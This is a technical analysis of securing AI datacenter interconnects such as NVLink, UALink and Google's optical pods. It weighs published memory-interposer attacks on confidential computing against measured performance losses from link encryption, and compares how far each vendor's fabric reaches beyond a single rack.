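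| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Extracted Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

TEE.fail also affected NVIDIA's products. With a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could forge the CPU's attestation report. They then presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, so applications passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running with no protection.

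Intel and AMD did not treat these results as flaws to fix. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and it did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. It noted that an optional integrity check on newer processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the DDR5 attack. AMD planned no mitigations for either attack on its processors, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

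NVIDIA's position is less consistent. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, published two months before TEE.fail became public, lists stopping memory interposers as one of NVIDIA's goals, but Intel and AMD, whose processors protect the memory, do not promise to stop them. CyberInsider reports that NVIDIA acknowledged the researchers' findings, but the company does not appear to have published its own notice.

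Some of the proposed remedies still depend on perimeter security. Intel suggests that machine owners use certificates to show customers which machines they control, and therefore how well those machines are protected. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check whether a server is in a secure cloud facility. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the time needed for the TEE.fail attack at 15 minutes. At that speed, an intruder could finish before guards arrived if the site allowed them 15 minutes to respond.

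### What carries over to NVLink

Memory was an easier target than NVLink because its signals follow published industry standards and its modules plug into sockets. It is also slower. DDR5 typically carries about 5 gigabits per second on each data wire, and an NVLink lane is roughly 40 times as fast. TEE.fail used cheap second-hand equipment, but there is no comparable supply for NVLink, so its $1,000 budget is a poor guide to the cost of an NVLink tap.

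Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of tapping a memory bus at around $170,000. Their own equipment cost less than $1,000. Before anyone had built the cheaper version, an operator could reasonably have concluded that hobbyists were not a threat. Current estimates for NVLink are even less reliable because they rest on informal judgements rather than an actual attempt.

Battering RAM also weakens the argument that a tap would be noticed because it disturbs the system. Its device sat in the data path and still passed the start-up checks. NVLink's tighter signal margins may make a hidden device harder to build, but attestation alone would not detect one.

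The memory traffic in these studies was encrypted, and WireTap and TEE.fail could extract information from it only because the same data at the same address always produced the same ciphertext. On an unencrypted NVLink fabric, an attacker who captured and decoded the signal could read the data immediately. AES-GCM encrypts the same data differently each time, so if NVIDIA uses it on NVLink, as it does between CPU and GPU, the WireTap and TEE.fail methods should not work there.

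However, TEE.fail also suggests that an attacker may not need to tap NVLink. Someone with access to a B300 server could attack the CPU's memory and forge its attestation report, and the customer might then release a model's key to an unprotected machine. Encrypting NVLink would not prevent this. The memory studies are therefore evidence against relying on confidential computing without a guarded building, and against assuming that most attackers cannot tap hardware.

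### What evidence would settle the question

Nobody appears to have published a physical interception of NVLink traffic. The closest public work is *NVBleed* (Zhang et al.), which inferred activity using software alone. The lack of a published attack is weak evidence that taps are difficult, because few university labs own an NVL72 rack and an intelligence agency that had succeeded would keep it secret.

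An independent laboratory could test directly how hard it is to tap a link inside a rack. One team would try to tap links in a working rack under realistic limits on time and access, while another watched the error records and inspected the hardware. Some visits should be ordinary repairs with no tap, so the inspectors could not assume every visit was an attack. The laboratory could publish the cost, the time at the rack, the share of traffic recovered, and the rates of detection and false alarms, without explaining how to build the tapping device.

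The test would need many attempts. If monitoring misses a share p of taps, the chance that it catches all of n independent attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Monitoring that misses 9.5% of taps would still have about a 5% chance of detecting all 30 taps in a test, so a perfect score would not rule out a miss rate that high. Showing with 95% confidence that monitoring misses fewer than one tap in 100 would take about 300 detections in a row.

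The result would also depend on the attacking team's skill. If experts with a state-sized budget could not recover usable data, operators would have a much better reason to leave the links unencrypted. If a small team with ordinary laboratory equipment succeeded undetected, it would be hard to justify relying on locked racks, even against criminals. NVIDIA could help by lending the laboratory a rack and publishing the normal range of error rates for its links. The laboratory would have to repeat the test for Rubin and Kyber, because their faster signals and different construction could change the result.

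## What encrypting the links costs

An operator that encrypts its links does not need to know how easily someone could tap them, but encryption slows the system. Published estimates of the loss range from about 1% of throughput (the work a machine finishes per second) to more than half. Much of that spread has little to do with NVLink. NVIDIA appears to offer link encryption only as part of confidential computing, and benchmarks usually measure confidential computing as a whole.

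| Cost | Cause | Work that suffers most |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting NVLink | The hardware encrypts and checks traffic between GPUs | Jobs that split a model across GPUs |
| Encrypting CPU-to-GPU transfers | The CPU encrypts data in software and copies it through a staging area | Loading models and restoring saved conversations |
| Submitting work | Each command from CPU to GPU crosses an encrypted channel | Generating text for a few users at a time |
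| Lost fabric features | The switches stop copying data and adding it up | Large all-reduces |
| Operational burden | Some tools and network features stop working | Training across many servers |

Calculations inside the GPU are almost unaffected. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8% of its normal speed.

### The cost on NVLink itself

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared confidential and ordinary runs on one server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors. They kept the disks, model files and GPUs the same, and changed only the GPUs' confidential mode and the protection around the virtual machine. They tested NVLink on four of the GPUs.

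| NVLink test | Ordinary | Confidential | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies by the GPU's dedicated copy hardware | – | – | 11–12% slower |
| Copies by programs running on the GPU | – | – | 18% slower |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% slower |
| All-to-all exchange | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% slower |
| Delay for a small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | About 4 times as long |

The paper reports a 10% loss for both group operations, but its own measurements give the higher figures above. A reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* had said that performance "will not degrade" because the hardware encrypts at nearly the full speed of the link. That was too optimistic, but a job slows by the full percentage only if it spends all its time communicating.

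The time to send a message of m bytes is roughly

T = L + m/b,

where L is the fixed delay and b the bandwidth. With 900 gigabytes per second in each direction and an 11% loss, a 1-gigabyte message takes about 1.26 milliseconds instead of 1.11, or 13% longer. The 32 kilobytes of activations for a single token take nearly four times as long, because almost all of the time is fixed delay.

The extra delay on small exchanges may not come from encryption. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, tested B300 and H200 servers for Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models inside confidential machines. With confidential computing on, large transfers on the B300 kept 89% of their bandwidth, and each small exchange took 10–15 microseconds longer. On the H200, which does not encrypt NVLink, large transfers kept 94% and the extra delay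 was 9–13 microseconds. Verma and Drean suspect that bookkeeping in NVIDIA's firmware causes the delay.

If the causes of the H200's 6% loss produce the same loss on the B300, encryption accounts for only about 5 percentage points of the B300's 11-point loss. This estimate is rough because it compares different chips. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole 11-point loss to encryption, but they had no run with confidential mode on and NVLink encryption off.

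Yin and Wang copied data between two B300s in a confidential virtual machine at 510 gigabytes per second. Encrypted NVLink is therefore still far faster than the CPU connection, but they did not repeat the copy with confidential mode off, so the test does not show how much encryption slowed it.

### Slower commands and copies from the CPU

A GPU waits for the CPU to submit the small programs, called kernels, that it runs. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting one kernel took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 microseconds without it. With all eight GPUs in a confidential partition, each launch took about 31 microseconds.

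Generating a token can require hundreds of kernel launches. Confidential mode made a simulated step with 181 launches take 2.41 times as long. When the software recorded the launches as a CUDA graph, which the CPU starts with a single command, the step took only 4% longer.

Real software often records only parts of the step. With vLLM, a popular program for running language models, the throughput of a 9-billion-parameter model on one GPU fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Each step took 2.28 milliseconds longer, which Asad and Grunseid attribute to about 185 submissions at 12 microseconds each.

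Yin and Wang explain a similar loss differently. In their vLLM test on one B300, throughput fell by 26%, and they traced nearly all of the slowdown to 1,138 small operations that allocated memory and copied data into it. Each took 44 times as long as normal. They ruled out slow launches as the main cause. The models and software versions differed, so both explanations could be right. Either way, the slowdown occurs on a server with one GPU, which sends nothing over NVLink.

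Software changes can recover much of the throughput lost in confidential mode. vLLM normally copies finished tokens back to the CPU while it prepares the next step, but confidential mode makes it wait for each copy. Yin and Wang turned off this overlap with one setting and raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. Without confidential mode, throughput was 4,522 tokens per second, so the setting closed 57% of the gap.

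They also wrote a patch that moves the waiting to a separate thread. With up to 512 requests at once, throughput rose from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, against 6,020 on the ordinary machine. The paper says this recovered up to 92% of the gap, but 92% is the share of ordinary throughput that the patched system reached. The share of the gap it closed is

(5,518 − 5,026) ÷ (6,020 − 5,026) ≈ 49%.

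Yin and Wang had to return the B300 server before they could repeat this test.

The 34-fold figure for loading a model compares two loaders that both ran in confidential mode, so it measures how poorly the default software suited that mode rather than the cost of encryption. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load a 59-gibibyte model, and a loader designed for confidential mode took 8.4 seconds. Even a single encrypted channel, at the measured 11.3 gigabytes per second, would transfer the model in less than 6 seconds.

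### Results for running models

Asad and Grunseid's headline loss of 1–3% applies to well-configured inference, meaning the use of a trained model. Their full results vary much more.

| Model and set-up | GPUs | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, which cannot overlap copying and computing | 1 | 1.7–2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified SGLang | 1 | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | 1 | Under 1% in most tests with varying load; up to 6.5% with other text lengths |
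| Qwen3.5-9B, unmodified vLLM | 1 | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, tensor parallelism | 4 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, tensor parallelism | 8 | 2.8–3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of only 256 tokens | 8 | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, no tensor parallelism in its attention layers | 8 | 11% with 4,000-token prompts; 2% with 32,000 |

The patches for SGLang, another program for running models, move the copying of finished tokens to a separate thread, much as Yin and Wang's patches did for vLLM.

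NVLink matters more when a model runs on several GPUs. The GPUs process the whole prompt at once, which produces large all-reduces that they have to wait for. They then generate the answer token by token, with much smaller exchanges. A longer answer spreads the delay from the prompt over more tokens, so MiniMax's loss fell from 14% with 256-token answers to about 1% with 2,048-token answers.

The loss also depends on how the developer divides the model. When two GPUs shared MiniMax's attention layers, the loss grew from 9% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. An operator can reduce the loss by using no more GPUs than the model needs. MiniMax on four GPUs delivered 94% of its eight-GPU throughput and lost about half as much to confidential mode.

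### Results for training

Training loses more because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data throughout the job. Asad and Grunseid trained two models on all eight B200s:

| Model | Ordinary step | Confidential step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter dense model, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

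The paper's summary gives a range of 10–13%, but this leaves out the 8-bit run, so training that depends on 8-bit arithmetic may exceed it. The paper recommends 16-bit numbers for confidential training, and these were also slightly faster in its ordinary runs.

Verma and Drean measured fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further. Throughput fell 21% for Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s, with all weights updated, and 18% for Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s. The H200 slowdown cannot come from NVLink encryption, because those GPUs do not encrypt NVLink. It is hard to reconcile with Asad and Grunseid's view that the training slowdown comes entirely from encrypted communication.

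With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the loss grew to 30% on the B300s and 32% on the H200s. LoRA needs less calculation per step but many of the same commands and exchanges, so the fixed overhead takes a larger share of the time.

### How NVIDIA's 98% compares

NVIDIA says that confidential inference on Blackwell runs at up to 98% of ordinary performance. In its own B300 tests of the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, performance fell by 2.0–7.5% with 1,000-token prompts and 1.0–3.6% with 8,000-token prompts. The average loss over all 14 tests was 3.9%, so 96% would be a fairer summary.

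NVIDIA used SGLang with patches for confidential mode. It ran the ordinary server used for comparison without symmetric memory, an option that NVIDIA says elsewhere can make small and medium exchanges up to 2.5 times as fast on eight GPUs. A fully tuned ordinary server might therefore have outperformed the confidential one by more.

Tinfoil's results look much worse because many of them used vLLM without such patches. With the large Kimi K2.6 model on eight B300s, the delay between tokens rose by 118% for a single user with a short prompt and by 49% for 32 users with long prompts. With patched software, Verma and Drean saw increases as low as 1%. Operators can budget more accurately from a test with software and traffic similar to their own, because no single percentage fits both sets of results.

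NVIDIA sells the chips and benefits if customers think confidential mode barely reduces performance. Tinfoil sells services that depend on the mode, and also benefits if customers think tuning it takes expertise. Phala and apparently Confidential.ai, where Asad and Grunseid work, are in a similar position to Tinfoil. The high performance losses these smaller companies report are harder to dismiss as marketing, since such figures could put customers off.

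### Whether the switches can still add up data

Besides adding up data, an NVSwitch chip can copy one GPU's data to many others, which is called multicast. Programs use both features through NVIDIA's multicast functions.

NVIDIA's documents confirm that some confidential modes disable multicast. According to its operations guide from autumn 2025, multicast functions return an error in single-GPU mode and in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode. The guide does not cover Blackwell's eight-GPU mode, but multicast is also unavailable there, according to Asad and Grunseid and to Verma and Drean. NVIDIA also patched SGLang to avoid a multicast requirement in confidential mode, which supports their account.

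Verma and Drean say that Blackwell's switches are outside the trusted part of the system and so cannot process readable data, whereas Hopper's switches are trusted. That would fit a design in which the GPUs encrypt traffic to each other and the switches hold no keys. But NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list multicast as unsupported on Hopper too, even though its NVLink traffic is readable. The loss of multicast alone therefore does not prove that Blackwell's switches cannot decrypt traffic.

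Without help from the switches, the GPUs typically pass partial sums around a ring or along a tree. In a ring of N GPUs, an all-reduce of S bytes makes each GPU send

2S(N − 1)/N.

Each GPU ideally sends its S bytes of data only once in an all-reduce if the switches do the additions. When the GPUs do them instead, each one sends 1.75S bytes with eight GPUs and 1.97S with 72. Together with the 11% loss of bandwidth, this could make a large all-reduce take up to 2.0 times as long on eight GPUs and 2.2 times as long on 72. The GPUs also have to use some of their computing capacity for the additions.

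Asad and Grunseid's all-reduce took only 19% longer in confidential mode. However, their ordinary run reached about a fifth of the link's rated speed, so it may not have used the switches to add up data. Their result is therefore a weak guide to how much speed a well-tuned cluster would lose.

The effect depends on how the developer divides the model. Tensor parallelism could lose the most because it relies on all-reduces. Expert parallelism sends different data to each GPU, so the switches could do little to reduce its traffic anyway. When GPUs gather sharded weights, multicast reduces the data each one sends but not the data it must receive, so a large gather may take about as long without it. Small gathers can still slow down. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.31.2*, the notes for its communication library, describes using multicast to shorten their delays.

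Losing these features would matter more in a rack than in an eight-GPU server. According to NVIDIA, the GB300 NVL72's software lets trays share multicast memory, so developers may already have written training programs that depend on it.

### Features and tools that stop working

The most serious loss for a large training cluster is probably GPUDirect RDMA. Asad and Grunseid found it blocked on the B200, so data bound for another server has to pass through the CPU's encrypted staging area. They measured that path at about 10 gigabytes per second, a tenth of the network card's capacity. Yin and Wang reached 34–40 gigabytes per second by running several processes at once. If each GPU had to send a 13.9-gigabyte share of its gradients to another rack, the transfer would take about 1.4 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second, compared with 0.14 at the card's full rate.

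A newer method, TDISP, could remove this obstacle by letting a GPU or network card exchange encrypted data directly with a confidential virtual machine, without the staging area. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it as a future option for Blackwell with compatible CPUs. Asad and Grunseid say it was not yet available on their system.

Engineers also lose some of the tools they use to find slow code. The performance counters are unavailable, and the GPU's usual event timers become unreliable. Software that uses those timers to choose the fastest kernel can pick a slow one unless someone adapts it. NVIDIA provides a development mode that restores the counters, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation, so engineers cannot use it for protected production jobs.

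These limits make mistakes more likely, even in benchmarks. Asad and Grunseid first measured a 16% loss on a workload where the true figure was 2%, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a bad state. They restarted the machine between later tests. They found no increase in power use, and the mode uses only about 700 megabytes of a B200's memory.

### What the slowdown costs over a 90-day run

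If encryption reduces throughput by 3%, a 90-day training run takes

90 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 92.8 days,

or about 2.8 days longer. The measured losses in training would add more:

| Assumed slowdown | Extra days |
|---|---|
| 3% lower throughput | 2.8 |
| 11% longer steps, as in Asad and Grunseid's mixture-of-experts test | 10.0 |
| 13% longer steps, as in their 16-bit test | 11.9 |
| 24% longer steps, as in their 8-bit test | 21.7 |
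| 21% lower throughput, as in Verma and Drean's full fine-tuning on B300s | 23.9 |

On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, 2.8 days is about 6.7 million GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that is $20 million. The developer could instead buy about 3,100 more GPUs, or 43 NVL72 racks, and finish on time.

With physical controls, the operator pays for guards, escorts, background checks, stronger walls and perhaps shielded racks. It also loses time while staff inspect parts or wait for a second person. Public prices for these controls at a cluster of this size do not appear to exist, but some of the expenses and delays are easy to compare with the slowdown from encryption.

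Suppose extra checks add eight hours of staff time to each tray repair and keep the rack out of service for two more hours. At 375 repairs a year, that comes to 3,000 staff-hours and 54,000 GPU-hours. Those GPU-hours are less than 1% of the computing time that would be lost to a 3% slowdown in one 90-day run. The loss from repairs would be larger if one idle rack held up a job on many others.

If construction or accreditation of the building delayed the whole cluster by 2.8 days, the developer would lose as much computing time as from the 3% slowdown. In a month's delay, it would lose about 72 million GPU-hours, nearly 11 times as much. A developer can avoid much of the delay by planning the secure hall from the start, but one that adds shielding to a finished building may have to shut down racks that are already earning money.

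Encryption slows every job that uses it, but an operator can leave it off for less valuable work. Walls and shielding cost the same whatever the racks are doing. The operator needs guards and locked doors either way, so encryption should be compared only with the additional physical protection it would make unnecessary.

### The missing measurements

All the measurements above come from servers with eight GPUs or fewer. Nobody appears to have published a paired test of encrypted and ordinary training across a 72-GPU rack, or across several racks. It is also unknown how much link encryption, multicast and the rest of confidential mode each contribute to the loss.

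A useful test would train the same large mixture-of-experts model on one Vera Rubin rack in four configurations:

| Configuration | Confidential mode | NVLink encryption | Multicast and additions in the switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Off | Off | On |
| B | Off | Off | Off |
| C | On | Off | Off |
| D | On | On | Off |

The difference between A and B would show the performance lost without the switch features, the difference between B and C the loss from the rest of confidential mode, and the difference between C and D the loss from link encryption itself. NVIDIA would probably have to supply special firmware for C. If the Rubin switches can still add up data in confidential mode, the testers should add a fifth configuration with everything on.

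The testers should repeat the runs, because the effect of encryption may be smaller than the normal variation. Asad and Grunseid's single inference runs varied by about 2 percentage points. If that is the standard deviation of one paired comparison, 16 pairs would reduce the standard error to 2 ÷ √16 = 0.5 points.

Running the same test on at least two racks would show the effect on scale-out traffic, where losing GPUDirect RDMA could reduce performance more than all the overhead on NVLink. An operator would also have to publish what its physical controls cost in staff, construction and idle racks to complete the comparison.

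## Whether the fabric stays inside one rack

The choice between guarding links and encrypting them changes when the links extend beyond one rack. NVIDIA plans scale-up fabrics that span eight racks, and a full pod of Google's Ironwood AI chips spans 144. Without encryption, the operator has to protect the space between racks as well as the racks themselves, whereas encryption works the same way however far the data travels.

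### What a rack door no longer covers

Suppose eight 72-GPU racks form one domain of 576 GPUs. If each GPU exchanges data evenly with all the others, 504 of its 575 partners are in other racks, so about 88% of its traffic leaves the rack. Developers would keep the heaviest exchanges within a rack where they could, but they would want the larger domain so that GPUs in different racks could work closely together.

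Links between racks are often optical because fast signals fade quickly in copper. NVIDIA is already near copper's limit inside the rack. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* reports that NVIDIA has cut the NVLink bandwidth of each Rubin GPU from the 3.6 terabytes per second it first announced to 3 terabytes per second, or 216 for the whole rack. The reported reason is that the signal was not clean enough at the planned frequency.

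Fibre removes one obstacle to tapping. Bending a fibre lets a little light escape, so an attacker can copy the signal without cutting the link or attaching a wire that causes echoes. The attacker still has to decode NVLink, and the receiver may record a slightly weaker signal. Fibre also gives off no radio emissions, which helps the defender.

The door lock and the seals on the cable cartridges do not protect fibres outside the cabinet. Electrical measurements cannot detect taps on fibre, so staff would need optical tests instead. A fabric this large also needs a second layer of switches to join the racks, and these may be in a separate cabinet. If the links pass through a less secure area, the operator also needs a protected cable route.

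Each maintenance visit exposes more fabric when the fabric spans several racks. If technicians replace or repair 1% of trays each year, they open a 27-tray rack about once every 3.7 years and some part of an eight-rack domain every five or six months. The building gets no more visits overall, but each one gives someone access to a fabric eight times as large.

Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, calls the GB200 rack "super touchy" and warns that loading a tray hastily can bend a pin and take the whole rack out of service. On NVIDIA's Vera Rubin, administrators can replace a switch tray while the rack keeps running. This avoids much of the disruption, but technicians then work beside cables carrying live data.

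A tap on a single fibre might yield very little, however. Take a 1,000-gigabyte model sharded evenly over the eight racks. Each rack holds 125 gigabytes and has to bring in the other 875. If the links between racks matched the full bandwidth planned for 72 Rubin Ultra GPUs, each rack would need 5,184 optical lanes at 200 gigabits per second. With the traffic spread evenly and each piece entering the rack only once, one lane would carry

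875 ÷ 5,184 ≈ 0.17 gigabytes,

or less than 0.02% of the model. An attacker would do better to tap a bundle of fibres or tamper with a switch in the second layer, so the operator should guard those most closely.

### NVIDIA's eight-rack designs

NVIDIA's NVL576 would join eight racks, each with 72 Rubin Ultra GPUs, into one NVLink domain, with copper links inside the racks and optical links between them. NVIDIA has built a working prototype called Polyphe from older GB200 hardware. NVIDIA's description of the NVL576 does not mention encryption, so it is unclear whether the rack-wide encryption it advertises for the Vera Rubin NVL72 would extend to the larger system. It is also unclear whether one fabric controller would set the partitions for all eight racks.

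In 2025, the name referred to a single system of 144 GPUs with four chips each, as heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains. A security assessment based on an older roadmap could therefore describe the wrong machine.

The NVL1152 would join eight Kyber racks, each with 144 GPUs, and use Feynman, the generation after Rubin. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, report that Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, described it as "all CPO" (co-packaged optics, which puts the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip). Patel and colleagues still expected copper links inside each rack. If Huang's description is right, those links will be optical too.

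Neither system is shipping. The NVL576 needs Rubin Ultra GPUs, which are due in 2027, and Patel and colleagues expected NVIDIA to build it only in small numbers for testing. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped by more than a year, to 2028, and that the NVL576 would probably be late or scarce too. According to *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), NVIDIA answered "Our roadmap is intact" but did not say whether it meant the original dates. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reported that suppliers in Taiwan did not expect the delay to change NVIDIA's chip roadmap.

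For now, NVIDIA's customers mostly receive fabrics that stay in one cabinet. NVIDIA is producing more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*. NVIDIA also introduced Kyber Galaxy at GTC, but this is an NVL72 system redesigned for use in orbit, not the Kyber rack.

Kyber also shows that a larger domain need not be harder to guard. A single Kyber rack would hold twice as many GPUs as an NVL72, but its midplane board would replace more than 20,000 cables, according to Tom's Hardware. The board has 78 layers and measures close to a square metre, so altering it unnoticed should be very difficult. SemiAnalysis attributes Kyber's reported delay to problems manufacturing the board.

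NVIDIA also considered bolting two ordinary racks back to back and joining them with copper. It reportedly dropped the idea after its largest customers objected to running two cabinets as one machine. The two racks could have shared one locked enclosure.

### Google's optical pods

Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) exchange data over the Inter-Chip Interconnect (ICI). Each chip connects directly to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid and passes on data meant for chips farther away. A rack holds a cube of 64 chips, four along each side. According to Google (2025), an Ironwood rack has 64 links through circuit boards, 80 through copper cables, and 96 optical connections that leave the rack.

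The optical connections go to separate racks of optical circuit switches. These use tiny mirrors to steer light from one fibre to another, as SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* explains, without turning it into an electrical signal or inspecting packets. A full pod has 9,216 chips in 144 racks, which implies

144 × 96 = 13,824

fibre connections between racks and switches. Locking the TPU racks would leave all of these outside, so Google has to treat the whole hall as the perimeter or encrypt the links.

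It is unknown whether Google encrypts ICI traffic. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes hardware that helps protect the "physical attack surface" of the company's systems, but this general aim does not establish whether TPU links are encrypted. TPUs reportedly did not support confidential computing in October 2025, but a company can encrypt a link without offering confidential computing.

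Google's method of separating jobs is easier to assess. The mirrors in its optical switches can divide a pod into slices, and two slices with no light path between them cannot exchange data over ICI, even if a user takes over every chip in one of them. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) list security among the benefits of these switches in their paper on the TPU v4, an earlier generation.

This separation has two limits. According to Lockwood, the smallest unit the switches could rearrange on the TPU v4 was a full rack of 64 chips, so smaller jobs that share a rack need some other barrier. Software also controls the mirrors, and Lockwood says rearranging a slice takes ten seconds. Someone who took over that software could connect a rack to the wrong slice, much as an intruder in NVIDIA's fabric controller could change a partition.

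The grid might make encryption easier to organise, because if each link is encrypted separately, only neighbouring chips need to share keys. Each of the 9,216 chips in an Ironwood pod has six neighbours, so 9,216 × 6 ÷ 2 = 27,648 pairs would share keys, compared with about 42 million if every possible pair had its own key. Chips that forward data between other chips could read it, but if they all belong to the same slice, they are already working on the same job.

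### What UALink permits and what AMD and Amazon ship

UALink is an open standard for scale-up fabrics, backed by AMD, Google, Amazon and others. *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification* (Kalyanasundharam, 2025) describes a fabric of up to 1,024 accelerators in one to four racks, with cables shorter than 4 metres. With cables that short, an operator could put the whole fabric inside one locked cage.

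UALink's designers first left security out, assuming other software would provide it. They added UALinkSec in version 0.7, according to Synopsys' *Securing UALink*. It protects against someone with physical access, including an attacker who planted an interposer earlier. In a confidential computing system, it also protects a tenant from the provider and from other tenants. The data stays encrypted from one accelerator to the other, so the switches in between do not need to decrypt it.

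UALinkSec is optional, so a buyer cannot infer from UALink compliance that a system's links are encrypted. Integrity protection is a further option, so a system could encrypt its data without detecting an attacker who changed it.

UALink also has partitions, called Virtual Pods. Each switch divides its ports into groups that cannot communicate with one another, and a Pod Controller manages these groups. As with NVLink, the separation depends on the controller being trustworthy.

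UALink Consortium's *Specifications* describes "In-Network Compute", a newer part of the standard in which the fabric helps process data as well as carry it. As with SHARP on NVLink, the switches may need readable data, so this feature may conflict with encryption. A maker that offers both should say whether customers can use them together.

Chip makers can already buy designs for UALinkSec. SemiWiki reports that a Synopsys module encrypts at the full 200 gigabits per second of each lane. Cadence offers a design for 8 to 1,024 accelerators and says it adds no delay, which is hard to take literally because encryption takes some time. Both products are components, so they show that a maker could build an encrypted UALink system but not that anyone has shipped one.

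According to Hardwareluxx, AMD's Helios rack uses UALoE, which carries UALink traffic over Ethernet, and provides 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU and 260 terabytes per second for the rack. Those figures imply 72 GPUs. A customer cannot assume that Helios includes UALinkSec just because UALoE and UALink have related names.

Amazon's Trainium 3 chips also come in a rack-scale system, the Gen2 UltraServer. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) names it as a competitor to NVIDIA's racks. Customers should ask Amazon whether it encrypts the links and how it separates jobs, rather than infer the answers from other makers' systems.

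| Fabric | Reach | Encryption on the links | Separation between jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | One rack, 72 GPUs | Yes, according to NVIDIA; check that the mode is available | Partitions |
| NVIDIA NVL576, not shipping | Eight racks, 576 GPUs | Unknown | Unknown; probably partitions |
| Google Ironwood | 144 racks, 9,216 chips | Unknown | Optical switches between racks; unknown within a rack |
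| UALink 1.0, a specification | One to four racks, up to 1,024 accelerators | Optional, with integrity as a further option | Virtual Pods |
| AMD Helios | One rack, 72 GPUs | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon Trainium 3 | Rack-scale; exact reach unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Whether scale-out encryption would work

Engineers already know how to encrypt fast links between racks, because scale-out networks have long needed it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* compares three methods, all designed for networks such as Ethernet, but does not cover scale-up fabrics.

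| Method | Where it encrypts | Main drawback for a large AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Between directly connected ports, so usually hop by hop | Each switch along the way can read the data |
| IPsec | Between two endpoints, through any switches in between | Hard to manage when many endpoints need separate connections |
| Ultra Ethernet's transport security | Between network cards | New, and incompatible with older methods |

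The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group, published its encryption method in June 2025. It encrypts packet contents but leaves routing information readable, so switches can direct traffic without keys. An eavesdropper could still see which machines were communicating and how much they sent.

Speed should not rule out MACsec or IPsec. Both use AES-GCM, the cipher NVIDIA uses between CPU and GPU, and can support terabits per second, according to an article in Semiconductor Engineering. But a Rubin Ultra GPU would send up to 14.4 terabits per second over NVLink, as much as nine of the fastest Ethernet ports the article describes. A 72-GPU rack would need enough capacity to encrypt the traffic of 648 such ports.

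Delay from encryption is a harder problem. UALink's designers want a request and its response to take less than 1 microsecond. In a fabric with two layers of switches, data may cross four links to reach a GPU in another rack. If the hardware encrypts and decrypts the data on each link, a round trip takes 16 operations, eight each way. At an assumed 20 nanoseconds each, they would add 320 nanoseconds, about a third of UALink's target. Encrypting and decrypting only at the two GPUs would take four operations and add 80 nanoseconds.

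MACsec is also inefficient for small packets because it can add 32 bytes to each one. That is less than 1% extra on a 4,096-byte packet but 12.5% on 256 bytes, the most a single UALink write carries. Scale-up fabrics handle many small reads and writes, so their designers have good reason to build encryption into the fabric's own format, as UALink's designers did.

Larger domains also need more keys if every pair of GPUs shares its own. An NVL72 rack needs 2,556 keys, while 576 GPUs need 165,600 and 1,024 need 523,776. The hardware could instead derive its keys from one secret for each job. This is much easier to manage, but an attacker who extracted the secret from one GPU could read the whole job's traffic.

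A manufacturer could also encrypt only the optical links. Some optical modules will have MACsec built in for connections between data centres. A similar module for NVLink could protect the fibres between racks, while physical controls protect the copper links inside each rack. The switches would still handle unencrypted data, so they could keep summing values for the GPUs. MACsec would need changes to work with NVLink because NVLink is not Ethernet.

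### Where encryption becomes simpler

Whether physical protection is still the simpler choice depends more on whether every link stays inside a space the operator already controls well enough for the data than on how many GPUs the links connect. A Kyber rack with 144 GPUs on one circuit board could be easier to guard than two connected racks with 36 GPUs each.

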